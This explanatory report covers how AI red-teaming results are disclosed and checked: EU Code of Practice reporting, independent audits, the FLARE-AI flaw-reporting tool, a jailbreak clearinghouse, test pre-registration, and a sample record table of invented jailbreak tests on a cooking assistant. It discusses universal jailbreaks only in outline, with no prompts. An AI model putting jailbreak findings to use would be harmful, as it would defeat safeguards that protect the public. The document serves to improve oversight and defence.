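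The fines alone are unlikely to have much effect in either direction. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that a developer had misled people about biological weapons would probably cost that developer much more than the fines.

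### What EU regulators see

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for much more detail than the state laws, but developers send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Before release, a developer that has signed the Code sends the office a report with all the test results relevant to the most serious risks. The report explains how the developer ran and scored each test, compares the risks with and without safeguards, and describes the access and resources that internal and outside testers had.

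The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a developer from showing only its best examples, but if 10% of a model's answers were harmful, five samples would include at least one harmful one only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). The office can ask for more samples.

The Code also gives some independent evaluators better terms than the bounty NDAs do. Signatories must offer an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, unless the case is exceptional, such as when publication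 would materially increase the risk.

If these terms applied to every red-teamer, they would largely end permanent NDAs. But the Code lists bug bounties separately from independent evaluators, so a developer could argue that the 30-day limit doesn't apply to bounty participants. Developers also set the criteria for choosing the evaluators. And a company can decline to sign the Code and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

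EU rules are also meant to reduce companies' fear that reporting a problem will be used against them. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this principle to the EU's treatment of data breaches, where a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold.

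### Auditors with access to private evidence

Regulators have limited staff, and the public can't see what developers send them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' private evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. It argues that public information seldom shows whether a developer has softened or withheld bad results.

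Suppose the cooking assistant's developer ran five red-team exercises and described two in its system card. An auditor with access to contracts, payments and test logs could find the other three. The auditor could then report, without publishing any test prompts, that the card was misleading.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for leading AI systems generally.
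- Level 2 gives auditors more private information, relies less on the company's word and covers the whole organisation. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files, and only on the developer's premises. The developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, conclusions from an early June audit of Fable 5's filters would have lapsed when Anthropic replaced one of the filters after the Amazon report.

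Illinois has adopted part of this idea by requiring a yearly audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and reports whether the developer substantially complied with the relevant section of the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because that section includes the ban on misleading statements, auditors may have to check some safety claims against private test results.

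But much of the audit will measure the developer against its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a box-ticking exercise, and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the developer's.

The other main objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly forbade payments that depend on the result, and barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. It didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells red-teaming to a developer could also audit it. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and a body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Some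 of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits. That doesn't weaken their argument about private evidence, but it is a reason for somebody else to set the standards.

Audits also cost money, and developers may face different rules in each state. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own rules if the state decides that the federal audit and reporting requirements are at least as strict.

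### How FLARE-AI would send one report to several companies

Auditors can check how a developer handled a report only if the developer received it. In 2025, Longpre and many of the colleagues who had campaigned for safe harbours called for standard flaw reports and a shared way to distribute them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that does some of this.

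The researchers first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and their forms had from 7 to 53 fields across the 12 systems. Most forms recorded little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed to know its version and how the user had accessed it. A Claude model, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website than inside another company's product.

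Suppose Mara has signed no NDA and wants to report the universal jailbreak that works on two companies' cooking assistants. With FLARE-AI, she would take these steps:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions. The flaw has not yet caused harm, somebody with bad intentions could use it, and it does not involve child sexual abuse material. If it did, the form would stop and direct her to the right authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.
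2. The form uses her answers to choose the remaining questions. It asks how an attacker might use the flaw, but skips questions about harm that has already happened. Only six fields are compulsory, though she can fill in up to 30.
3. She names both assistants, and the form shows her the company policies that the behaviour may violate.
4. The tool produces a report that software can also read. She can download it and stop there, since by default the tool keeps no copy.
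5. If she wants to go further, the tool suggests recipients. She might choose both developers, the CERT Coordination Center and a public database of AI incidents.
6. It sends the report to each of them through their official email addresses or automated channels, and each recipient then decides what to do.

This would save Mara from filling in several forms, and the second developer would hear about the flaw even if the first kept quiet. But FLARE-AI can't make anyone answer, fix the flaw or agree to a publication date.

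The most serious objection to FLARE-AI is that it could spread a working jailbreak more widely. Longpre and colleagues agree that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, but say the tool doesn't keep one. That addresses the risk of a break-in at FLARE-AI, but not the risk that a recipient leaks the jailbreak. For a dangerous biological jailbreak, Mara would be wiser to send the prompt only to the affected developers and give the other recipients a description without it.

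Easier reporting will also produce more reports, including bad ones. The early questions should help staff sort them, and a shared format would make duplicates easier to spot. The researchers had red-teamers enter flaws they had already found into early versions of the form, then fixed several confusing parts. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The researchers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have agreed to connect to the tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it already sends submissions into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool doesn't file the reports that the new laws require from developers.

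### A clearinghouse that follows each report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks year-round and verify submitters' identities. Its staff would grade each jailbreak by a shared standard, with help from outside specialists. They would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo.

During the embargo, developers could share ways to block the attack. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would pay the finder from a developer-supported fund and help the finder publish with credit. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long developers took to fix them.

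These statistics would be valuable but could mislead, because a popular model with a generous bounty would attract more reports than an obscure one, just as Whisk had more published findings than Ladle. The clearinghouse would also have to publish how much effort went into searching each model, which it could collect only if finders recorded their failed attempts.

Repair times depend on what counts as a repair. Suppose a developer blocks Mara's exact prompt after two days but takes another 60 to block simple rewordings. If the first block counted as the repair, the developer would look fast, and other developers would learn to make quick, narrow repairs. A better rule would count the flaw as repaired only when an outside tester could no longer make a set of variants work.

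A clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks, so a breach could be very damaging. The CERT Coordination Center has long handled unfixed software flaws, which suggests that an independent body can do this work. Jailbreaks for biological weapons might need stricter handling. The clearinghouse could also delete prompts once developers had finished testing their fixes.

Developers might come to control the clearinghouse, because they would fund the rewards and help write the grading standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want outside specialists to check the models' answers, which would make such control harder. It would also help if governments or charities paid the staff and developers funded only the rewards.

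The large number of duplicate reports is a weaker objection to the clearinghouse than to a single company handling reports itself. If 300 people sent variants of one attack, the clearinghouse could group them once so that each developer wouldn't have to.

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited FLARE-AI and an agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to share information about jailbreaks as early steps. They want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. In the meantime, they ask developers to let bounty participants notify governments and other affected companies, which would only require changing the NDAs.

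### Registering tests before running them

A clearinghouse would collect successful attacks, but it would not reveal tests that a developer ran and never mentioned. Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials, and many now publicly register a trial's main outcomes before it starts, so that others can see if they later drop the trial or change what they measure.

The evidence that this helps is encouraging but not conclusive. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became normal for these trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after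 seeing the results, but the trials may also have changed in other ways.

Registration works poorly if nobody checks the results against the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that, in 58 of them, the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Goldacre and colleagues could detect this only because the plans were on record.

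A red-team registry could work in much the same way. Before an exercise, the developer would record the safety claim, the model version, the planned hours and what would count as success. It could keep the entry sealed until release to protect commercial secrets. If a developer registered five exercises but published results for only two, readers would know to ask about the other three.

Red-teamers can't list their attacks in advance, because they change tactics as they learn, but they can register the exercise and its definition of success. If they find something outside the plan, they should publish it and label it as unplanned. A rule that counted only registered findings would discourage the unplanned exploration that makes red-teaming useful.

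A developer could also cheat by running a private trial first and registering only the exercises it expected to pass. An auditor could catch this by comparing the registry with test logs and invoices, so registration would work much better with audits than without them.

None of the state laws requires a registry. The EU Code comes closest, since signatories must describe in advance the points in a model's development that will trigger extra tests. They don't have to publish a list of the tests.

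### A minimum public record

Developers and red-teamers could publish useful records without waiting for any of these institutions. The records below describe two invented tests of Whisk, the cooking assistant. They contain the facts readers need to weigh each result, but no prompts or harmful answers.

| | A finding | A null result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | No universal jailbreak for desserts | No universal jailbreak for desserts |
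| Registered in advance | No | Yes, 28 April |
| System | Whisk 3.1, public version, all safeguards on | Whisk 3.2, public version, all safeguards on |
| Tester | Mara, independent, later paid a $5,000 bounty | Three pastry cooks, paid a fixed fee by the developer |
| Access | Ordinary customer account | Customer accounts, plus a view of which filter blocked each prompt |
| Scope | Text chats in English | Text chats in English |
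| Search effort | 36 hours, 1,150 prompts, about 15 distinct ideas | 240 hours, 6,000 prompts, about 60 distinct ideas |
| Definition of success | One method gets answers to at least 9 of 10 set requests | One method gets answers to at least 9 of 10 set requests |
| Result | One universal jailbreak, after 22 hours; 46 answers to 50 requests in repeat runs | No universal jailbreak; 14 narrow ones |
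| Check on the result | Developer reproduced it on 23 March | Outside reviewer read 200 failed attempts and found no missed successes |
| Reported to developer | 20 March | 22 May |
| Repair and retest | First repair, 12 April, missed 2 of 40 variants; second, 24 April, stopped all 40 | Developer repaired all 14; the cooks confirmed this on 10 June |
| Other systems affected | Ladle, repaired on 28 April | Not tested |
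| Withheld | Prompts, answers and type of attack, to prevent misuse | Prompts, answers and types of attack, to prevent misuse |
| Published | 1 May | 12 June |

Mara's record shows that one person with an ordinary account defeated the safeguards with less than a day of work. That is much more informative than "an outside researcher found an issue, which we fixed". The record also shows that the first repair was incomplete, which a developer might prefer to leave out.

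The null result is better evidence than the statement "experts found no universal jailbreak" because readers can see its limits. By the rule of three, the 60 ideas give an upper bound of about 5% on the share of such ideas that work. Counting all 6,000 prompts instead would give a bound of 0.05%, which is far too low.

Even a record like this could help attackers slightly by revealing that a jailbreak was possible. Publishing after the repair removes most of the danger, and experienced attackers already assume that every model has weaknesses. When a flaw can't be repaired, the developer could publish the record without the search time or the affected model's name, and say that it left them out.

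The record would take a few hours to write if testers kept notes during testing, but much longer if they had to reconstruct the numbers afterwards. A large developer with thousands of minor findings could reasonably publish totals for most of them and full records only for universal jailbreaks and the tests behind its main safety claims. These records should include every null result behind those claims. Otherwise, a developer that published only its failures would look worse than one that published nothing, and the rule would discourage honest testing.
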